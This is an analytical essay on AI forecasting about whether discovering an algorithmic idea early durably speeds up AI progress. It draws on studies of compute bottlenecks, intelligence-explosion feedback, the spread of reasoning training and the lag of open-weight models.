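Some ideas help less as scale increases. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many that work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Forethought cites a study that found that data filtering helps at low compute but hurts when compute is plentiful enough. The advantage from finding such an idea first shrinks at the frontier, even if nobody else ever finds it.

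Nobody has measured f(C) for post-training methods, which are the ones safety researchers would most like to know about. Epoch AI thinks RLHF and training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for models like GPT-4 and GPT-5. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is no good attempt to reward. Christiano similarly thinks chain-of-thought prompting spread when models became good enough to benefit from it. If the same is true of RLHF, the years researchers spent developing it on small models did little to speed up AI. But models were large enough by the time of ChatGPT, and from then on a head start of even a few months could make a useful product arrive sooner.

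## Whether compute limits the discovery of new algorithms

Even an idea that works at today's scale has to be tested, which takes compute. If compute for experiments is scarce, a company that tests one idea early has to test another later, so new capabilities may arrive no sooner. Whether this happens depends on how far researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder.

### What goes into a discovery

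In the simple model, algorithmic progress had only one input, experiment compute. Economists usually add labor:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ, where R = F(K, L)

A is still algorithmic efficiency, but R is now research effort. K is experiment compute, and L is the labor of human or AI researchers. F is the production function for research, which gives the effort a company gets from each combination of the two. A common choice is

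R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The halves give both inputs equal weight, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), because they can estimate it from what companies buy:

σ = percentage change in compute per researcher ÷ percentage change in wages relative to the price of compute

If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using 5% more compute per researcher, σ is 0.5. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

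Example – More researchers but the same chips

A company starts with one unit of labor and one unit of compute, so its research effort is 1. It then adds researchers without adding chips.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
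| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitution) | 5.5 | 500 | no limit |

At σ = 0, the new researchers add nothing because they have no chips to work with. An outsider who gives this company an untested idea only lengthens the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. With perfect substitution, an hour of thought always replaces the same amount of compute, so the idea adds to total research output.

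The value of σ matters most when labor grows enormously, as it might if AI systems did the research. One early idea is a small addition by comparison, and its effect depends more on what the company spends on each input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, 10% more labor raises research effort by about 3%.

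Suppose a discovery would cost a company $1 million in labor and $2 million in compute. An outsider who supplies the untested idea saves the company at most $1 million, while one who also supplies convincing test results saves it $3 million. A head start therefore tends to be worth more when the person who finds the idea has already paid for the experiments.

### Opposite results from the same companies

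Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, research compute and chip rental prices between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

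The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper over the decade, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee.

The alternative version measures research compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. If research compute grows from 30 units to 300 while a frontier training run grows from 10 units to 100, the company can still run only three such experiments. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean almost no substitution.

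The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The lower value would make labor and compute weak complements.

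Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reason to doubt the estimate near zero. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not. Companies also pay very high prices for both researchers and chips, which would make little sense if either added nothing.

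The baseline estimate implies that a good idea can replace many experiments, so finding one early preserves some of the lead. Under the other estimate, an idea found early displaces another idea unless it comes with its own compute.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the total compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

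A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to develop. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the training of one model over many GPUs, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

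However, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If both trends continue, a typical discovery will use a shrinking share of the world's chips. But the compute that a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, so each discovery will cost more and fewer outsiders will be able to afford one. By 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s.

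These figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones. They also leave out most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models. But researchers with less compute would probably have designed smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

Barnett's results make it plausible that a university group or a safety researcher can find an important idea without using any of a frontier company's compute. In the displacement example, an idea like that left the field one idea ahead. But the company still has to test the idea at its own scale before relying on it, and that test displaces another. The head start therefore lasts to the extent that the compute would have gone into finding the idea rather than testing it.

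### If algorithms simply follow compute

The time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues takes the opposite view. Experiment compute is the only input to research, and over time

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experiment compute

Slower growth in compute therefore holds back both algorithmic progress and training runs, so agents that can handle one-month tasks arrive four to seven years later in the forecast.

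Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. As training compute rose, the time horizon rose at a similar rate in both families. This result supports their assumption about training compute, but it isn't evidence about whether experiment compute drives discovery.

They also tried adding human researchers. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version leaves out AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than a company's staff.

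Recent progress fits poorly with a model in which compute alone determines progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came from methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning, which raised capabilities while using a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI likewise attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models. One discovery can evidently raise capabilities above the trend for a while, even if experiment compute determines the long-run trend.

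In the model, an idea that doubles efficiency lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. The horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so the idea gives a lead of about 3.2 months, nearly the same as in the simple model. That lead again fades within months.

### What contestants achieved on eight GPUs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified each record by where its main idea came from:

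| Origin | Example | Combined speedup | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | The FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7 times | 55% |
| Adapted, with significant changes | Extra connections between layers, borrowed from an image model | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented for the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 times | 14% |

Almost all of the first 20 records imported or adapted existing ideas, as contributors caught up with published research. A third of the later records were new inventions. A METR researcher sorted the records with the help of an AI model, so the boundaries between categories are a matter of judgment.

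The contest shows that ideas developed on a small machine can be useful in other settings. Contributors invented Muon for the speedrun, and it was later used to train the frontier-scale models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But the contest doesn't show that eight GPUs were enough to discover the methods behind the 31-fold gain, because most of that gain came from ideas developed elsewhere on other hardware.

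The rules also fix the hardware for one training run, not for research as a whole. Nobody recorded how many failed attempts preceded each record, or how much compute they used. Each record also shortened the next experiment, so by the end contributors could run about 31 tests in the time one had taken at the start. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, not from running the same operations faster.

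An efficient training method found early can therefore ease the shortage of compute for experiments. If a method halves the compute that each small experiment needs, a company can also test ideas it would otherwise have had to put off. Other early ideas, such as a better way to serve customers, may take experiments to develop without reducing the compute that later ones need.

### Could AI researchers speed up progress without new chips?

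So far, humans have done most of the labor in these studies. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while hardware stayed fixed. If better software and more AI research then kept speeding each other up, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

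Example – Ten doublings when the first takes a month

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and all ten take 3.3 months. If r is 1, they take ten months. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, and all ten take nearly four and a half years.

Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r for several fields, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Their best guess for AI software is roughly 1 to 4, with a lot of uncertainty. But all of this progress happened while compute was growing, so r might be much lower on fixed hardware.

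One estimate puts σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress only about six times faster. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that allowing for compute cuts r about threefold, to below 1. The same cut would lower Eth and Davidson's range to about 0.3 to 1.3, which spans 1, so either side could still be right.

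Forethought gives several reasons why a figure from manufacturing may be too pessimistic:

- The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, while AI labor could grow by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.
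- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the number of experiments can grow while the number of chips doesn't.
- AI researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. None of this has a close equivalent in a factory.

Forethought's preferred range for σ is about 0.83 to 1. With 1,000 times the labor, research effort would be 10 times higher at the low end of that range and 32 times higher at the high end. With 100,000 times the labor, it would be 20 to 316 times higher. Compute would therefore matter much more late in an explosion than at the beginning. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

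Both sides are guessing about a situation nobody has observed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would be far more informative than factory data or 27 observations from four companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor can replace human labor, but it excludes limits on experiment compute by design, so it leaves the question open.

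Cunningham and colleagues add that a lack of training compute could stop an explosion even if limits on experiments did not. If new algorithms only help in very large training runs, AI researchers on fixed hardware might invent excellent methods they cannot use. They might also look for methods that suit small runs, which companies have had little reason to do while their compute was growing.

If software progress can accelerate on constant hardware, the hardware schedule no longer cancels a head start. Suppose an early idea brings the first fully automated AI researchers forward by a month, and nobody else would have found it by then. Everything that follows also comes a month earlier. But if progress stays close to a compute limit, the extra AI researchers mostly wait for experiments, and work on the early idea is held up in the same way.

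### How strong the feedback is now

In a paper released in July 2026 and revised that September, Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would speed up research enough to produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which capabilities keep rising faster without any growth in human labor or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

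Their condition for the acceleration is

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They put the last term at about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between capability and training compute. Each index point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

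The best available estimate is that each point of model improvement currently raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them roughly four times as productive after Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, and 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. Some of the research budget also goes to experiments, so a 9% gain in productivity would raise total research effort by less than 9%. The feedback is growing stronger, though, and an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the effect of the next one. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

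Even a strong feedback loop could run out of improvements to make. Suppose training a model involves two necessary calculations that each take half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced the compute for that calculation almost to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so a period of very fast progress would only double efficiency.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) reports that two of its authors do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

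METR's separate test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun found a more modest effect. METR estimated the largest budget at which an agent working alone finds at least as much improvement as people would for the same money. It was between $0 and about $3,000, while a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The best agents found real improvements cheaply and then stalled. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its agents wasted many of these experiments. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, the tests leave out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so current models may do considerably better.

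At the feedback strength estimated for mid-2026, an early idea doesn't set off a self-sustaining chain of further discoveries. It may slightly speed up the next few steps, which makes the lead fade more slowly. If the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain such a chain, finding an idea before then matters more, because the field will have less time to rediscover it before progress takes off.

### When AI writes the code but progress stays steady

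Suppose an AI company reports that AI writes most of its code, yet the company's own capability index keeps rising at a steady rate. A month later, an executive there says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, and AI may now supply much of the increase. A company can also release models more often while its best models improve at the same rate. The executive may also be using "recursive self-improvement" loosely. METR notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The index would be better evidence about speed because it tracks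 capability over time.

The index has stayed steady alongside so much AI-written code, as one would expect if code were no longer the scarce input. The scarce input may instead be experiments, or people's judgment about which experiments to run. If experiments are scarce, an early idea helps the company mainly when it comes with test results or reduces the compute that other tests need. If judgment is scarce, a good idea is valuable even without results, because the company can use it to choose its next experiment.

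## How soon others find or copy the same idea

A good idea gives a company an advantage only until other companies have it too. In the simple model, h stood for the time until someone else would have found the idea, and the examples just assumed a value for it. Real dates can replace some of that guesswork, but what they show depends on how the other group got the idea:

- Independent rediscovery: it finds the idea without knowing that anyone else has it.
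- Copying after publication: it reads the inventor's paper or code and applies the method.
- Copying after a demonstration: it sees that something works and has to find out how, with few or no details from the inventor.

Only independent rediscovery measures h. The time a competitor takes to copy shows how long the inventor stays ahead, which can be much shorter.

Example – A short lead and a long head start

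Suppose Company A finds a method in January 2027 and publishes it in June, and Company B starts using it in August. Without Company A, nobody would have found the method until January 2029. Company A stays ahead of Company B for seven months, but the field has a head start of two years. Quick copying lets more developers use the method during those two years and does not remove the field's head start.

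The time a company takes to copy a demonstrated idea is usually a lower bound on h. A company that knows something works can justify spending money on it and can skip some dead ends, so it would probably have taken longer without the demonstration.

### Simultaneous discovery in the history of science

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the parts for it. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, reported on 264 such cases and argued that repeated discovery is the normal pattern in science. Scientists often drop unfinished work when they see the same result in print, so the second discovery never enters the record.

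The weakness of this evidence is that a list of repeated discoveries can't show how many discoveries nobody repeated. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated the problem in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one apple at random on a tree with 1,000 apples:

| Men who reach for the same apple | Apples expected | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
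| None | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Chance alone produces close to the numbers of pairs and triples that Merton found. Yet 368 of the 632 apples chosen, or 58%, are chosen by only one man. Merton's cases are therefore compatible with a world in which most discoveries have a single discoverer. They are also compatible with his own view, because real scientists, unlike the blindfolded men, can see when a discovery has been made and work on something else.

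The lists also count discoveries as simultaneous whether they came hours or years apart. They include both calculus, which Newton worked out about ten years before Leibniz, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day. In AI, a ten-year head start could easily outlast the time left before powerful systems arrive, while a head start of a few hours would be useless.

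### Chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF

According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of GPT-3, including players of AI Dungeon 2, discovered chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong, but the players found that it could often solve them if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. The volunteer research group EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered the technique. The paper that made "chain of thought" its usual name came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, as Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*.

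Gwern uses a simple calculation to explain why writing out the steps helps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it solves the problem 95% of the time. Breaking a problem into easier steps can therefore raise the success rate as much as using a far larger model would. But a small model makes too many mistakes on each step to gain much, and the technique seemed to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters.

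Almost anyone experimenting with GPT-3 could have stumbled on the idea, but making it work was nearly impossible without access to such a model. The first player to find it probably put the field ahead by a few weeks. A prominent paper in the summer of 2020 might have had a larger effect, because researchers took more than a year to adopt what the players already knew. By 2023, developers routinely trained models on reasoning written out in this way.

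RLHF was published years before it was widely used. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in 2017, using it to train programs that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. OpenAI had applied it to language models by 2019. Few other companies did the same for several years, although the method was public. DeepMind trained its Sparrow chatbot with RLHF in 2022, but its researchers had helped write the original paper.

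Less than eight months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Meta released Llama 2 with a detailed account of its own RLHF training. Only a few laboratories had used RLHF in the five years after it was published, but it spread within months once a popular product used it. Models had also improved a great deal by 2022, so ChatGPT may not be the only reason RLHF spread. We can't use these dates to test Christiano's claim that someone else would have developed RLHF, since every later group could read the 2017 paper.

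### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

Reasoning training is the best-documented recent case. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company published the model's test scores and said it had used reinforcement learning to train it, but kept the details secret, so anyone who wanted to copy o1 had to work them out from what OpenAI had shown.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone could download, with a paper showing that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning-like behavior. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls this "a really big deal". Other developers could then copy the method from a publication instead of from a demonstration. By the end of 2025, nearly every major laboratory had released models with reasoning, according to Willison's *2025* (2025).

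In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a proprietary model with an equal or better score first became publicly available to when an open model's weights were released. By this measure, R1 came 130 days after OpenAI's o1 preview. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025, six and a half months after the preview. OpenAI took the record back 16 days later with o3.

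How long DeepSeek would have taken without o1 is uncertain. It was already working along these lines before o1, since its *DeepSeekMath* paper of February 2024 described the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. This suggests that several groups could have found the idea, but both companies had seen o1 four months earlier. For reasoning training, h was probably more than four months, and these dates set no upper limit.

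R1's scores may also make OpenAI's lead look shorter than it was. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, asserts that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. According to the report, open models from the summer of 2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay for. By that standard, a competitor can match a test score in four months but take much longer to match the product.

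### What a later discovery would have cost

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking each curve against later data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

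The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of task may have sped up less.

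Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. We can use these rates to estimate roughly how much a delay in reasoning models would have slowed progress.

Example – Reasoning models arrive six months later

In six months the frontier rises by 7 points with reasoning models and by 3 without them. If every developer had started on reasoning models six months later, the frontier would have been lower by the difference, 4 points, once they had caught up with the one-off jump. That is 3.4 months of progress at 14 points a year. A six-month head start would therefore have brought later progress forward by 3.4 months, a little over half its length.

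The result is close to Christiano's half-year estimate for a one-year gain, but here part of the gain disappears because ordinary progress would have continued anyway, not because funding and chips are slow.

The 3.4-month estimate could be too high. Companies moved their best researchers and much of their compute to reasoning models, so other models might have improved by more than 6 points a year if reasoning models hadn't existed. The calculation also assumes that late starters would have progressed at the same 14 points a year. If they could have gone faster, because they had more chips by then or could skip early mistakes, they would have made up some of the 3.4 months.

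### Why Anthropic sped up a year after OpenAI

The history of individual companies gives some idea of how a late starter does. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared companies' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI had the best models for much of the time in between, so its acceleration looked like an acceleration of the whole industry.

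Anthropic may have sped up because it got the full benefit of large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI. This is simpler than the common explanation that AI agents had become good enough to help build new models, which nostalgebraist doubts. If reasoning training had doubled the speed of progress and agents had then doubled it again, the frontier should now move four times as fast as it did at first. But each company sped up only once, by a factor of about 2.

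Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after the o1 preview, so it had the basic idea for much of that year. If nostalgebraist is right, a well-funded competitor needed five months to produce a version of the method and more than a year to get most of the benefit. Some of what it was missing may have been practical knowledge, such as how to run reinforcement learning at a very large scale and which tasks to train on.

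Better data support the competing explanation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied the company's internal performance data, compute, staffing and surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning training could have been one of them, so it may have started the acceleration and AI agents may have kept it going.

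Model size could also have contributed. In November 2026, a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and suggested that Anthropic's progress jumped when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and was about 1.6 times as fast afterward. A jump of some kind would help explain how quickly Anthropic caught up. Without one, if Anthropic had advanced by 16 points a year and OpenAI by 14, for example, closing a 5-point gap would have taken two and a half years.

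Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years before insiders reached a near-consensus, in late 2025 and early 2026, that Anthropic had pulled ahead. The October 2026 *Epoch Brief* by Mantell and Stewart lists the two companies as tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, with Google close behind.

In the scenario "AI 2027", the leading company was pulling further ahead of its competitors by late 2025 because it could produce better training data and algorithms. *AI in 2025* notes that OpenAI and several others had instead clustered around the same level by then. Whatever advantage OpenAI's lead in reasoning training gave it in 2024, it did not grow into a lasting lead over Anthropic.

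That is weak evidence about the head start of the whole field. Anthropic could learn from o1, the R1 paper and what developers did with reasoning models in 2025. If OpenAI had never built o1, Anthropic would have had none of this to copy, and its own acceleration might have come even later.

The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence against the idea that compute alone sets the pace of the frontier. If it did, companies that buy chips from the same suppliers should speed up at about the same time, unless their shares of the supply diverged sharply. OpenAI and Anthropic sped up about a year apart. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

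Compute still helps determine how much a company gains from a method. Epoch AI warns that reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and much more compute for answering each question, so its data can't separate the effect of the new idea from that of the added compute. If a company had found the method in 2024 but had no spare chips, its progress would have sped up less.

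### Who gains from a more efficient method

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a method can spread quickly without letting followers overtake the leader. Better algorithms and cheaper chips both reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This has two effects:

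- The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance.
- The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level for the same money.

Example – One method and three developers

Suppose a capability needs 100 units of compute under the old method, and a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

| Developer | Effective compute before | Effective compute after |
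|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 10 | 100 |
| Small | 1 | 10 |

The medium developer can now build a model with the capability. Without the improvement, it would have had to wait 20 months, assuming its compute grew fourfold a year. The small developer has to wait for another tenfold improvement. The large developer already had the capability and can now train a model that nobody could have trained before.

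The large developer still has ten times as much effective compute as the medium one, but only the large developer reaches a level that no one had before. If the idea is scale-dependent, the large developer's lead grows. For example, if the idea multiplies effective compute by 25 for the large developer and by 10 for the medium one, the large developer would have 25 times as much as the medium one. When a new capability appears suddenly at some threshold, the developer with the most compute may be the only one to have it for a while.

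Pilz and colleagues also describe a case in which followers do catch up. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has little practical value. When performance has a ceiling like this, a more efficient method gives leaders almost no benefit but still helps everyone else get closer to them.

The example assumes that every developer gets the method at the same time, spends a constant amount on compute and uses only models it has trained itself. If the large developer keeps the method secret, it gets the performance effect immediately and the others get nothing until they copy or rediscover the method. If a company releases a model's weights, people can use the model without paying to train it.

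An early discovery can change both when the first developer reaches a dangerous capability and when many developers can reach it. The first date matters more for the risk of a single leading company losing control of its AI, and the second for attacks by criminals using widely available models. The second date may depend heavily on algorithms because small groups can't buy many more chips.

### The lag of open-weight models in 2026

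Open-weight models give a regular measure of how long it takes for a capability to spread beyond the leading companies:

| Source | Comparison | Lag behind proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |
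| Mozilla | Epoch Capabilities Index, average gap | about 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that agents can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The Mozilla figures are from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the cybersecurity figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the first two rows, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using a single set of benchmarks to compare all years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI. The lag may be shorter on a test that developers have had time to prepare for than on new work.

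Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight agents can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. That seems unlikely for developers who depend on copying, since they have less to copy as they approach the frontier.

These lags show that a capability in a public product tends to spread within three to seven months. They combine the time to learn a method with the time to get enough compute, and some developers shorten both by distilling a leading model. The lags are a poor guide to h because the developers of open-weight models can study the products they are trying to match.

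They also start from the day a proprietary model came out, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A method that a company uses only internally may give others no visible demonstration to copy. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows useful things its competitors have not yet found. If it is right, those ideas could remain exclusive for longer than the months it took to copy o1.

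## Unused compute as a reason a head start may last

A company gains most from keeping an idea secret when it already has the chips to use it. Companies may be in this position, with more compute than their methods can turn into better models. The next improvement then depends on finding a new idea, and someone who finds it a year sooner can bring the improvement forward by as much as a year. The argument that head starts wash out assumes instead that researchers have plenty of ideas, compute is scarce, and the next capability arrives with the next chips.

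A compute overhang is a stock of compute that current methods do not exploit. It can include chips that are in use, as all but a few were in 2026, with demand growing faster than supply. A chip used to answer customers' questions can be part of the overhang if a new method would make it far more valuable in a training run, because the company can reassign it within weeks.

### Unused chips, methods and abilities

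Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that almost every plan for slowing AI down leaves something unused. Depending on the plan, it can be any of these:

- Compute: a company has chips that it could switch to building more capable models.
- Algorithmic progress: researchers have discovered better methods, but nobody has used them in a large training run.
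- Capability: an existing model could do more than people get from it, because nobody has prompted it well, trained it further or released it.

OpenAI's models show how large a capability overhang can be. The table gives their pretraining loss and their score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
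|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in score (130, 132.9 and 140.5) despite having the same loss of 0.279.

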